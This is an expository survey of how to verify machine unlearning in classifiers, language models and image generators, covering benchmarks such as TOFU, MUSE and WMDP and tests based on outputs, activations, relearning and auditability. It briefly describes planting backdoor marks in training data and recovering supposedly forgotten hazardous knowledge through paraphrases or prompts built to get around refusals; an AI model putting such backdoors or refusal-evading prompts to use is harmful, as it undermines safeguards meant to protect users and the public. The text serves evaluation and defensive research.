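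When a model must forget a concept, the main difficulty is still listing all the training data that contain it. A valid proof can establish that the company retrained without the 300 photographs of police uniforms that its staff found, but not that the staff found every such photograph.

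## Checking a deleted class through outputs and internal activations

Without proof that the provider retrained, a verifier has to test the model. If the provider claims that its classifier has forgotten all 6,000 horse images, a verifier with black-box access can submit photographs of horses and count how many the classifier labels correctly.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) reports results for networks that had to forget one class of CIFAR-10. The original network labelled 99.2% of the class correctly. A network retrained without the class got 1.5% right, and networks treated with four approximate methods got between 4.5% and 12.8%. The gap was wider in the average probability given to the correct label, which was 5.3% for the retrained network and 13.4% to 25.7% after the approximate methods.

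The company can reduce both figures to zero by hiding the horse output. The verifier should therefore also check how the classifier divides its probability among the other nine labels.

### What a retrained classifier calls a horse

A classifier trained without horse images still assigns every photograph probabilities that add up to 100%. It classifies a horse using features learned from other classes, so it gives most of the probability to similar animals and very little to ships. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) analyses how models retrained without a class classify examples from it, which earlier work had largely overlooked. The paper uses this analysis to design a membership inference attack for whole classes, which exposed weaknesses in existing unlearning methods.

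For example, suppose that retrained classifiers, shown a photograph of a horse, give average probabilities of 60% for "deer", 25% for "dog" and 15% for the other seven labels together. An unlearning method that pushes the outputs towards equal probabilities produces a classifier that gives each of the nine labels about 11%. Neither classifier recognises horses, but an attacker can tell them apart by checking the probability of "deer" on a few photographs.

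Hiding the horse output leaves a less obvious trace. When a network trains on a horse with the usual log-loss, the gradient lowers the score of each wrong label in proportion to the probability the network gives it. If a horse gets 30% for "deer" and 1% for "ship", the gradient pushes the "deer" score down 30 times as strongly. This trains the network to distinguish horses from the classes they most resemble. A network retrained without horses doesn't get this training, so even after the company hides the horse output, the original network may still give horses a lower "deer" score than the retrained one would.

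The verifier can turn this into a test by training some comparison networks with horses and some without, hiding the horse output in the first group, and recording the probabilities each network gives to the nearest labels. A small classifier then learns to tell from these probabilities which group a network belongs to. The verifier needs several networks of each kind because the way a network divides probability between "deer" and "dog" also varies with the random seed.

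*On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* also proposes an unlearning method that corrects the weakness by reweighting the output distribution. Passing the test is still weaker evidence than failing it. Matching the retrained model's outputs is enough for "weak" unlearning, but Zhou and colleagues showed that a model's outputs can satisfy existing tests while its representations stay unchanged.

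### Marks planted before training

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that a user can prepare before handing over data she may later withdraw. She plants a backdoor in the data. For example, a photographer could add the same small pattern to some of her pictures and label them "truck". A network trained on these pictures tends to associate the pattern with "truck". After asking for deletion, she submits n marked pictures and measures the share r that the classifier labels "truck".

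Let p be the probability of that answer if the company kept her pictures, and q the probability if it deleted them. The value of q is above zero because a classifier sometimes answers "truck" by mistake. She chooses a threshold t between q and p and concludes that the company deleted her pictures if r ≤ t.

Suppose p is 90%, q is 10%, and she makes ten queries with a threshold of five. If the company kept her pictures, there is a 0.16% chance that five or fewer queries return "truck" and she wrongly concludes that it deleted them. If the company deleted them, there is a 0.015% chance that six or more return "truck" and she wrongly accuses it of keeping them. These figures assume that the queries succeed or fail independently, but they all go to the same network, so most of them may fail at once if it learned the mark badly.

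The test also depends on knowing p. *TruVRF* (2024) points out that defences against backdoors, which a provider may use during training, can remove the effect of the mark. If p falls to 50%, the same ten queries miss retained pictures 62% of the time. Thirty queries with a threshold of eight would reduce the two errors to 0.8% and 0.2%, but the photographer would first have to know that p had fallen. If a defence removes the effect completely, the result looks the same as deletion. The mark is also a security risk, because anyone who discovers the pattern can make the classifier label other things as trucks.

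Planted marks work for testing whether a model has forgotten a user's own records because only her pictures carry the pattern and she knows which ones do. To use them for police uniforms, someone would have to mark the photographs before training, including the 900 that nobody has listed. Even then, the test would show only whether the classifier had forgotten that the pattern means "truck", and a classifier can forget that and still recognise uniforms.

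### Membership tests on photographs that a model has unlearned

Ordinary membership inference needs no preparation by the user, but Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that it is biased for checking unlearning. The attack learns to separate members of the training set from non-members. The verifier then applies it to photographs that the network trained on and later unlearned, which may look like neither group.

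Their proof concerns the attack's error rate. Let F_t be the distribution of features on which the attack trained, and F_u the distribution for the unlearned photographs. With high probability,

error on F_u ≤ error in training + statistical term + √(½ D∞(F_t ‖ F_u)).

The statistical term shrinks as the attack gets more training examples. D∞ is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any feature value is more common in F_t than in F_u. The last term adds 22 percentage points to the bound if that factor is 1.1, and 59 if it is 2. If the factor is above about 7.4, the term adds more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

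The inequality doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is unavoidable and makes unlearning look better than it is. It is an upper limit on the error, and a higher limit allows more mistakes without showing that the attack makes them or whether they make unlearning look better or worse. The extra term is also positive after perfect forgetting, because the two distributions still differ. The forgotten photographs look like non-members, while F_t contains both members and non-members.

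Siddiqui and colleagues' relearning experiments better support this warning, because models regained the ability to recognise forgotten aeroplanes even when a membership attack had found little evidence of them.

The alternative, called statistical membership inference, makes no decision about single photographs. It treats the features of the unlearned set as a mixture,

F_u ≈ (1 − ρ)F_m + ρF_n,

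where F_m is the distribution for members, F_n the distribution for non-members, and ρ the share that looks like non-members. With one activation the idea is simple. If it averages 10 for members, 6 for non-members and 7 for the unlearned photographs, ρ is (10 − 7)/(10 − 6), or 75%.

An average of 7 could also mean that every photograph had moved three-quarters of the way. In a mixture, the difference between the two groups' averages would add 3 to the variance, so the basic version of the method compares covariances as well as averages. A second version, SMI-M, uses the maximum mean discrepancy.

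Sun and colleagues tested both versions on networks retrained without a random 5% or 10% of the data, for which the right answer is 100%. In the six settings in the main text, SMI-M gave 90% to 94%. LiRA, a strong per-example membership attack, classified 84% to 90% of the photographs as non-members. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, SMI-M gave 90% for retraining, 76% for SCRUB, 63% for fine-tuning and 33% for Fisher noise. A verifier should compare an unlearned model with the retrained model's 90%, because even retraining doesn't reach 100%.

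SMI-M's statistical calculation took about four seconds, whereas training a single stand-in model took 41 minutes. The method needs roughly 20 photographs per class, so the photographer's 100 horse photographs would be enough. Sun and colleagues report that the mixture assumption can fail badly when someone deliberately perturbs the inputs.

The tests don't cover the removal of a whole class, and the method would be hard to use for one. The verifier needs retained training photographs that resemble the forgotten ones, but the retain set has no horses. If it used dogs and deer instead, the estimate would mix the effect of training with the ordinary differences between animals.

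### Comparing activations before and after

A verifier with grey-box access can check whether the network's internal response to horses has changed. Zhou and colleagues propose a test for this, representation unlearning verification (RUV), which runs the original and unlearned networks on the same photographs and gives each photograph four scores.

*Activation route shift* measures whether different activations respond in the two networks. It lists each network's activations above zero and, separately, its largest tenth. Each pair of lists gets a score of one minus their overlap, which is the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either. If each list has four entries and they share two, the overlap is 2/6 and the score is 0.67. The final score is the average of the two pairs' scores.

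*Representation shift* is the cosine distance between the two activation vectors, which grows as the angle between them widens. It ignores their lengths, so doubling every activation doesn't count as a shift.

*Neighbourhood persistence gap* compares the ten reference photographs nearest, or most similar, to the horse in each network. If five photographs appear in both lists, the lists contain 15 different photographs in total, and the score is 1 − 5/15 = 0.67.

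*Manifold rank drop* measures whether a photograph of a horse still lies close to other horses. It finds the similarity between the photograph and its nearest reference horse, then ranks that similarity against the corresponding ones for the reference photographs. A fall from the 60th percentile to the 10th gives a score of 0.5. When the request is to delete the whole class, the retain set has no horses to serve as references, so the verifier uses horses the company never trained on.

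Any further training changes some activations, so the verifier also scores an equal number of retained photographs and subtracts their average score. To check the removal of the photographer's 100 horse photographs, it would use 100 retained horse photographs. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculates the four differences each time, which shows how large the differences can get by chance.

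RUV expresses each real difference as a number of standard deviations above the shuffled average. It takes the second largest of the four values and accepts the model if that value exceeds the second largest from about 95% of the shuffles. With values of 3.1, 2.4, 0.8 and 0.2, it would use 2.4. One unusual measure therefore can't decide the result by itself, and an unlearning method can pass without affecting all four. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, this rule was right 99.1% of the time for requests to delete a class, compared with 94.5% for a rule using the largest value and 91.9% for one using the smallest.

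Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of celebrity faces, using networks unlearned by full retraining, SISA and four approximate methods. RUV accepted 98.9% of the unlearned networks when the request was to remove a whole class or person, and 94.9% when it was to remove a random tenth of the training data. The best output-based test scored 5.8 and 5.1 percentage points lower, respectively. RUV also rejected at least 99% of the networks in which only the outputs had changed.

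The deletion of a class is easier to verify than the deletion of individual photographs because removing a class rearranges the representation in the last layer before the labels. RUV examines only that layer for a class and the earlier layers for individual photographs. When it used the last layer for individual photographs, its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 74.2%.

White-box access alone wouldn't have given a better result. The test from *TruVRF* measures how strongly the forgotten data would change the weights, which requires gradients. For requests to delete a class, it rejected just 15.7% of the networks in which only the outputs had changed. The gradient of the log-loss depends on the error in the output, so changing the output also changes the gradient.

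### Whether changed activations mean forgetting

RUV's accuracy figures count accepting a model as correct if the provider ran an unlearning method, even if the method didn't remove the information. RUV accepted SCRUB in about 95% of requests to delete individual photographs, although further training easily reverses SCRUB. Further training also easily reverses Circuit Breakers, which deliberately changes the representations. A model's activations can therefore change a lot while the knowledge remains recoverable.

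The test detects more than a difference between two networks. Zhou and colleagues included three updates that forgot nothing in the requested class: more training on all the data, unlearning of a different set, and more training on the class with its correct labels. RUV rejected them 98.9%, 97.6% and 96.8% of the time. Without the retained photographs as a control, its overall accuracy on class requests dropped from 99.1% to 84.2%.

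RUV was worse at detecting incomplete deletion. In one experiment, the researchers requested the removal of a CIFAR-10 class but left some or all of it in the data when they retrained. RUV accepted 0.6% of the networks when all the photographs remained, but 84.2% when three-quarters had been removed, leaving about 1,250. A network trained on that many photographs of a class would probably recognise most new ones, so the verifier should also count correct labels.

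The shuffling also assumes that forgotten and retained photographs would respond alike if no unlearning had taken place. This is reasonable when comparing 100 photographs of horses with 100 others of horses. When the verifier compares horses with dogs and ships, ordinary training might affect one class more than another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that using equal numbers of photographs doesn't solve this. The high rejection rate for ordinary further training suggests that this difference between classes did little harm on CIFAR-10, but a verifier would have to repeat that control on other data.

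RUV avoids retraining by using the original model, but the company then has to keep the classifier that learned from the deleted photographs until the verifier has finished, and give the verifier access to it. The verifier also needs evidence that this is the old classifier. A commitment made before the deletion request, as in the cryptographic schemes, could provide that evidence.

The verifier must also trust the software that reports the activations. Zhou and colleagues assume it reports them faithfully and leave open how to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The method therefore works best when the verifier runs both models on its own machines.

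### Limits on accuracy for nearby weights

White-box access lets the verifier examine networks with slightly different weights. In *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call forgetting "shallow" if a small change to the weights can undo it. They made ResNet-18 networks forget one class of CIFAR-10, then trained them to recover it, letting the weights move at most a fixed distance η.

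After gradient ascent or an update based on influence functions, accuracy on the class returned almost to its original level. After fine-tuning on the retain set, accuracy stayed close to a retrained network's at η = 0.4 and was even lower at η = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does better because it makes many more updates on the retained classes. In some classes, the images had small perturbations designed to make them hard to learn from, but the pattern was similar for ordinary classes.

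An attack tries only one way of changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a theorem that covers every direction. The verifier makes many copies of the network, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each weight, and records every copy's accuracy on horses. Now suppose someone shifts the original weights by a distance of at most η and then adds the same kind of noise. With probability at least q, the resulting accuracy is no higher than the recorded accuracy at percentile

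Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For q = 90% and η = σ, this is the 98.9th percentile. If only 1.1% of the noisy copies label more than 12% of horses correctly, then after any shift of up to η, at least 90% of noisy networks will get no more than 12% right.

The theorem certifies a limit on accuracy for randomly perturbed networks near the released one. It doesn't certify that the company deleted any data. The limit also doesn't cover every individual network within η, so it may not hold for someone who retrains the classifier, since they get one particular set of weights and have no reason to add noise.

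The noise also makes larger distances difficult to cover. To reach η = 0.4 with η = σ, the verifier would need to add noise of 0.4 to every weight, 20 times as much as weight distortion adds before repairing the network. At that level, the noisy copies would probably recognise nothing, including dogs and cars, so a verifier who gets a low limit for horses should also measure the limit for retained classes. Using a third of the noise raises the relevant percentile to about 99.999, which takes more than 100,000 noisy copies to estimate.

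A second theorem extends the limit to certified unlearning. If unlearned and retrained networks are (ε, ζ)-indistinguishable, with ζ in the role of δ, the verifier can compute the limit for one reference network and apply it to an unlearned one with probability at least

e^(−ε) · (P − ζ),

where P is the share of retrained networks within η of the reference. With P = 95% and ζ = 0.01, this is 85% for ε = 0.1 and 35% for ε = 1. The theorem also allows the unlearned weights to shift by a further η, but the proof doesn't account for this. The total distance from the reference could then be 2η, and the verifier in the example would have to use the 99.95th percentile instead of the 98.9th.

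A small P is likely to be the main obstacle for neural networks. Retraining with different seeds usually produces weights that are far apart, so there may be very few retrained networks within η of the reference. If P is no larger than ζ, the theorem guarantees nothing about the unlearned network, however small ε is.

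## Testing language models and image generators for forgotten concepts

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a verifier can at least check whether it still outputs "horse". A language model can produce the same fact in thousands of different sentences, and an image generator can put a police uniform into almost any picture, so no single output can show that either model has forgotten something.

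The definitions based on retraining are also harder to apply. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU* that language models learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so it is hard to know exactly what the training data contain. They also rule out the 2023 competition's method of comparing hundreds of retrained models, because language models cost too much to train. Researchers have therefore invented facts for models to forget, chosen documents they know a model has seen, or done without a retrained model.

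### Two hundred invented authors

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, parents' jobs and books. They then fine-tuned existing language models, which means training them a little further, on these 4,000 answers. Since the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. The forget set contains the answers about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The comparison model is the same original model fine-tuned without the forget set, which takes far less computation than training a language model from the start.

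The test checks whether a model prefers right answers to wrong ones. It uses a paraphrase of the right answer, because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training data unusually likely. For each question, the truth ratio is

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length),

where length is the number of tokens and the average covers five wrong answers. The exponent prevents long answers from seeming unlikely just because they are long. For example, an answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.4 has a total probability of 0.36 and an adjusted probability of √0.36 = 0.6.

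One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. Suppose a model trained on text about her gives the paraphrased right answer an adjusted probability of 0.6, and wrong answers such as "romance" an average of 0.1. Its truth ratio is 0.17. A comparison model that was not trained on text about her might give both 0.2, for a ratio of 1. If an unlearning method lowers the right answer to 0.01 and leaves the wrong ones at 0.1, the ratio is 10, which is also far from the comparison model's ratio of 1.

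TOFU compares the two models' ratios over the whole forget set with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test uses the largest difference between the shares of each model's ratios that fall at or below the same value. Suppose the comparison model's ratios on five questions are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the unlearned model's are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The largest difference is 1, because none of the comparison model's ratios and all of the unlearned model's are at or below 0.7. The p-value is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten numbers into two groups of five separate the five lowest from the five highest, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. If the unlearned model's highest ratio were 1.3 instead of 0.7, the largest difference would be 0.8 and the p-value would be 20/252, or 0.08.

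This p-value is TOFU's score for forgetting, called forget quality, and a value below 0.05 counts as failure. In the original experiments, all four simple methods failed on the smallest forget set. Forget quality never exceeded 0.01 for Meta's Llama-2-7B and stayed below 0.001 for the smaller Phi-1.5. On the larger sets, some methods scored well only by making the model unusable. The damage was worst on closely related material. When the task was to remove 5% of the invented authors from Llama, one method sharply reduced the model's performance on the other invented authors, reduced it less on real authors, and hardly affected general knowledge. These results are now out of date. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest set.

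A high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference, and a test with fewer questions is more likely to miss one. On the smallest set, which has 40 questions about two authors, a largest difference of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.054, which passes. On the largest set, which has 400 questions about twenty authors, the same difference gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, which fails. A method that passes on two authors and fails on twenty may therefore have left an equally large difference both times.

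### The same model with a different reference answer

The score also depends on which wording of the right answer is used in the ratio. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama model with 8 billion weights forget two of the authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible score. Unlearning improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced some deleted answers word for word, including one about an author whose father was a florist and mother a game developer.

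When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. The exact test can't give a value below about −22.7 with 40 questions, so this figure must come from a larger sample or a different calculation. Even −5.03 clearly fails TOFU's threshold, so the test correctly rejected the model. But researchers often compare methods by how much they improve a score, and this improvement came from a model that had forgotten very little.

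Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no fixed answers. It is called FADE, and for each question it adds two KL divergences,

FADE = KL(retrained ‖ unlearned) + KL(unlearned ‖ retrained).

FADE is estimated by having each of the two models write 100 answers to a question, then calculating how likely both models were to write each answer. FADE is also measured between models retrained with different seeds, to see how much two models differ when neither has seen the data to be forgotten.

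On TOFU, none of the five methods tested came close to that level. Gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on the retain set moved further from it as unlearning continued. One question was about the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another invented author. Three models retrained without the answer gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of 15%, 41% and 18%. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the deleted answers less likely than they were in the original model, the probability was about one in ten trillion, and the model wrote gibberish instead. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives". A model trained to prefer "I don't know" replies sometimes replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject, which a retrained model would hardly ever do.

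These answers show that the models differ from retrained ones, but not that the models still know the fact. A large FADE can come from leftover knowledge, refusals or gibberish. FADE is therefore suitable for testing deletion requests, since strange answers can reveal whose data the provider removed. For dangerous knowledge, a provider may well prefer a refusal to a plausible guess, even though refusals can raise FADE.

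### News articles and novels

In TOFU, the researchers wrote the data themselves, whereas *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real texts whose presence in the training data the researchers can control. The two collections are BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. The benchmark tests six properties. Three concern the person who wants the data removed, namely whether the model still repeats the text, answers questions about it, or reveals that it was in the training data. The other three concern the provider, who wants the model to stay useful, cope with large forget sets and handle successive removal requests.

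To test for repetition, the verifier gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the real one. To test for knowledge, the verifier asks questions such as what position a certain member of parliament was appointed to. The benchmark scores both tests with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. A lower score counts as better forgetting.

The privacy test instead compares the model with a retrained one. A membership inference attack tries to tell deleted passages from similar passages that the model has never seen. Its success is measured by the AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random passage from the first group above one from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The benchmark then calculates

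PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.8 scores 0.6, and one with an AUC of 0.2 scores −0.6. Both unlearned models reveal the deletion, the second through the Streisand effect.

Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced repetition and knowledge to some extent, but only one avoided severe privacy leaks. NPO was among the best at removing knowledge, but it often leaked and made the models much less useful.

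Yoon and colleagues note that the repetition and knowledge scores are absolute, so a model that refuses everything can score close to zero even though a retrained model would get some answers right. In the Harry Potter test, for example, the forget set contains the novels, but the retain set contains fan-written encyclopaedia pages about them, including a list of spells. A model retrained on those pages would still know a good deal about the story, so a knowledge score of zero would mean that unlearning had gone too far.

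Not every removal request needs all of these properties. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the right criteria depend on what the provider has to remove. A publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a novel may not mind if it can still describe the plot, but a patient whose medical record was in the training data probably wants the model to pass all three tests.

### Hazardous knowledge without a comparison model

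*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which serve as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. The fewer questions a model answers correctly, the more it is considered to have forgotten, and the test doesn't use a retrained model.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests its unlearning method on the WMDP benchmark. The forget set consists of papers and documents supplied with the benchmark, the retain set comes from Wikipedia, and a general knowledge test called MMLU measures how much other knowledge the model loses. The paper compares its method with RMU, Li and colleagues' unlearning method, which changes a model's internal activations on hazardous texts so that they point in a neutral direction. Two small language models answered fewer biology and security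 questions correctly after unlearning with the paper's method than with RMU, and scored slightly higher on MMLU.

A lower score on WMDP isn't always better, though. The best target is the score of a model that never saw the hazardous papers, but WMDP doesn't include one. Such a model would still know ordinary biology, so it could rule out some implausible answers and would probably score above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that scores well below 25% must have some way of recognising the right answers to avoid them, so it hasn't lost the knowledge.

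A low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Yoon and colleagues list many cases in which supposedly forgotten material came back after someone paraphrased the question, asked it in another language or embedded it in a prompt designed to get around refusals. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, one cause is that gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of a particular sentence, which raises the probability of other sentences, including some with the same meaning.

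Even rounding the weights, which companies do to make models smaller and faster, can bring knowledge back. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.409, rounding to two decimal places makes both values 0.41 and erases the change. Methods that change the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model, are especially vulnerable.

### What relearning can show about a language model

A verifier who has the weights can also run a relearning test. Suppose a language model answers 65% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions before unlearning and 25% afterwards. The verifier then trains it briefly on texts about the subject, and its score rises to 57%, which recovers 32 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 80%. This suggests, but does not prove, that the unlearning method hid most of the knowledge and removed very little.

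Learning a subject from scratch takes many examples, but recovering stored knowledge may take only a few. As with classifiers, some of the improvement after training may be ordinary learning. If the same training took a model that never knew the subject from 30% to 45%, and the unlearned model finished at 57%, only the 12-point difference between their final scores would suggest that the unlearned model had kept something.

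If the training texts contain the answers to the test questions, a high score is weak evidence that the model had retained the knowledge. A stricter test trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about others that can't be worked out from them. Training on texts unrelated to the subject is stricter still, because the model can't learn the forgotten facts from them. Cho and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training on related or even unrelated data undid unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same reasoning in their test of classifiers on retained aeroplane photographs.

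Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier work on language models, including Deeb and Roger (2024), for the distinction between deleting knowledge and suppressing it. Chen and colleagues found with their two Llama models that how much knowledge comes back depends heavily on the method.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses relearning to test the benchmarks themselves. It applies 12 measures of forgetting to versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, some trained to have the knowledge in question and some without it. A measure counts as faithful if its scores separate the two groups. To count as robust, it must not suddenly show more knowledge after the weights are rounded, and its score during relearning must not rise faster for an unlearned model than for a model that never had the knowledge. A faster rise probably means the unlearned model still had knowledge that the measure failed to detect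 before relearning.

The comparison model is easy to make for invented authors, but for hazardous knowledge someone has to train a language model from scratch without the relevant texts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) did this by filtering the training data, which provides the kind of model that WMDP lacks. A verifier could give an unlearned model and a filtered one the same additional training and compare how fast they learn.

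The comparison depends on how well the filter separates hazardous papers from ordinary chemistry. If it misses some hazardous papers, the test becomes too lenient. If it removes a lot of ordinary chemistry, the comparison model will learn slowly because it lacks the basics, and a model that has forgotten the dangerous material will appear to have retained it. The two models should therefore do about equally well on harmless questions from the same field before the relearning test begins.

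### Image generators that no longer paint like Van Gogh

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. A text prompt guides the steps. To test whether the model has forgotten a style, researchers usually prompt it for pictures in that style and use a separately trained classifier to count how many show it.

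Cho and colleagues examined this test on UnlearnCanvas, a collection of pictures in 50 styles. They fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion on the whole collection and applied four unlearning methods to it. The comparison models were trained without pictures in the styles of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. The table shows the results for Van Gogh. Its second column gives the share of requested Van Gogh pictures that the classifier did not recognise as his style, and the third gives the share of pictures in other styles that it recognised correctly. The last column gives the distance from a retrained model.

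| Model | Van Gogh not recognised | Other styles recognised | FADE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98% | 108.2 |
| Retrained | 99% | 93% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 66% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 72% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 51% | 149.2 |

EDiff and ESD removed the style almost perfectly, according to the classifier. But all four unlearned models were further from a retrained model than the original was, as measured by FADE, so leaving the model unchanged would have scored better. The same was true for Monet and Picasso.

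The difference is visible in the pictures. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently produced a recognisable style of their own across seeds, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. EDiff and ESD produced pictures without any particular style. Anyone who noticed that a generator's pictures lacked a style only when it was asked for Van Gogh could guess what its owner had removed.

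The FADE values for pictures are less exact than those for text. Calculating the probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues estimate it from how well each model predicts the noise in that picture. This assumes that the estimate is off by about the same amount for both models. A mismatch in these errors probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.9 and 149.2, but it might explain smaller differences between methods.

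An image generator may stop producing pictures in a style because prompts no longer guide it to that style, or because it can no longer produce such pictures at all. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) examines which of the two has happened. If only the response to prompts has changed, the generator may still be able to produce the style in another way. One way to test this is to add extra random noise while the generator is removing noise, which pushes the picture off its usual path.

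The paper sketches a proof that this can work, assuming that the altered model still responds weakly to the concept in some unfinished pictures. This assumption seems most likely to hold for methods that change how the prompt guides the model. Random noise can then lead the process to one of those unfinished pictures, so the finished picture has a nonzero probability of showing the concept.

That conclusion is too weak to prove that the model has retained the concept. Under ordinary conditions, random noise gives every kind of picture some chance of appearing, even from a generator that was never trained on a Van Gogh. The verifier therefore needs to compare how often such pictures appear. If 30 of 1,000 noisy attempts produced something like a Van Gogh, and a retrained generator produced one in 1,000, the verifier would have good evidence that the model had retained the style. If both generators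 produced only one, that picture would not be evidence about forgetting.

### Evidence for the person who asked

These tests help researchers compare methods, but someone who asked a company to delete her data also wants evidence that it did. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes a measure called auditability, which is how clearly the company can show that unlearning affected her data and left other data alone.

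The provider takes an answer from the training data and, for each token, calculates

ln(probability in the original model) − ln(probability in the unlearned model).

It then averages these values over the answer's tokens. If the original model gives every token of a deleted answer a probability of 80% and the unlearned model gives it 8%, the gap is ln 10, or 2.3. If the probability of every token in a retained answer falls only from 80% to 76%, the gap is 0.05. The auditability score is the probability that a random deleted answer has a larger gap than a random retained one. A score of 1 means that a single cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that the gap distinguishes them no better than chance. Tiwary and colleagues also try three related measures of the gap and report whichever separates the groups best.

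The researchers applied eleven unlearning methods to TOFU and MUSE and scored each for auditability, forgetting, retained knowledge and privacy. For the privacy score, an attacker who sees only the model's answers looks for refusals and repetitive text to tell questions about deleted authors from similar questions about people who were never in the data. In the paper's overview for TOFU, no method satisfied all four criteria. Eight were auditable and four protected privacy, but only one kept the rest of the model's knowledge intact. The table shows five methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had to forget 20 authors. Higher is better in every column.

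| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Privacy | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.745 | 0.278 | 0.960 | 0.623 |
| NPO | 0.872 | 0.604 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.710 | 1.000 |
| RMU | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.476 | 0.999 |
| UNDIAL | 0.759 | 0.489 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Results depended considerably on model size. RMU's retention score was 0.993 on this model but only 0.299 on one with 1 billion weights. SatImp, which the overview lists as not auditable, scored 0.776 for auditability on the smaller model and 1.000 on the larger one.

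Giving a user evidence of unlearning can conflict with protecting her privacy. RMU changed the model's behaviour on the deleted authors so clearly that the provider could prove it had treated them differently, but outsiders could notice the change too. Tiwary and colleagues found the same conflict with their method GapWiden, which trains the unlearned model until deleted answers have a large gap and retained answers have almost none. For gradient ascent, GapWiden raised the attacker's advantage over guessing from 0.10 to 0.30, where 0.5 would be perfect.

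A second step, GapVeil, hides the difference from outsiders. The original model drafts a reply, and the provider measures the gap between the two models on that draft. If the gap is too large, the draft probably contains deleted material, so the system rejects it and asks the original model for another without the rejected words. After three new attempts, the system gives the user the draft with the smallest gap. In the table's setting, GapVeil raised the average privacy score over all eleven methods from 0.753 to 0.993, and retention from 0.631 to 0.955. On the news articles in MUSE, average retention fell from 0.569 to 0.380, because the deleted and retained articles had so much in common that the filter also rejected good answers.

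The privacy scores are too favourable. They reach their maximum whenever the attacker does no better than chance, even if the attacker does much worse. But an attacker who consistently guesses wrong can reverse the guesses, as Tiwary and colleagues point out. When they allowed for this in a separate analysis, the attacker still had an advantage of 0.11 to 0.15 after GapVeil.

A more serious problem is that the original model, which learned from the deleted data, still generates every answer. The unlearned model only helps decide which answers to withhold. A user who requested deletion may therefore receive strong evidence about the unlearned model while the company keeps running the one she wanted changed. This arrangement may be enough to prevent disclosure, but it doesn't meet any definition of deletion based on retraining.

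Auditability also differs from forgetting when the unlearned model does write the answers. A model trained to say "I don't know" can get a perfect score even if the knowledge is still in its weights, because the deleted answers have become less likely. Exact unlearning can get a poor score if deleting the data doesn't change the model, as was usually the case for the clustering algorithm that Ginart and colleagues studied. The provider would then have no gap to show between the models before and after deletion. There could also be no gap after someone's news article is deleted if copies on several other websites stayed in the training data.

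The user also has to trust the provider, who holds both models and calculates the gap. Giving her access to the weights would mean others could examine them too, and Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to either model's weights might use the widened gap to extract the data she wanted deleted. They therefore consider the method unsafe for models with public weights.
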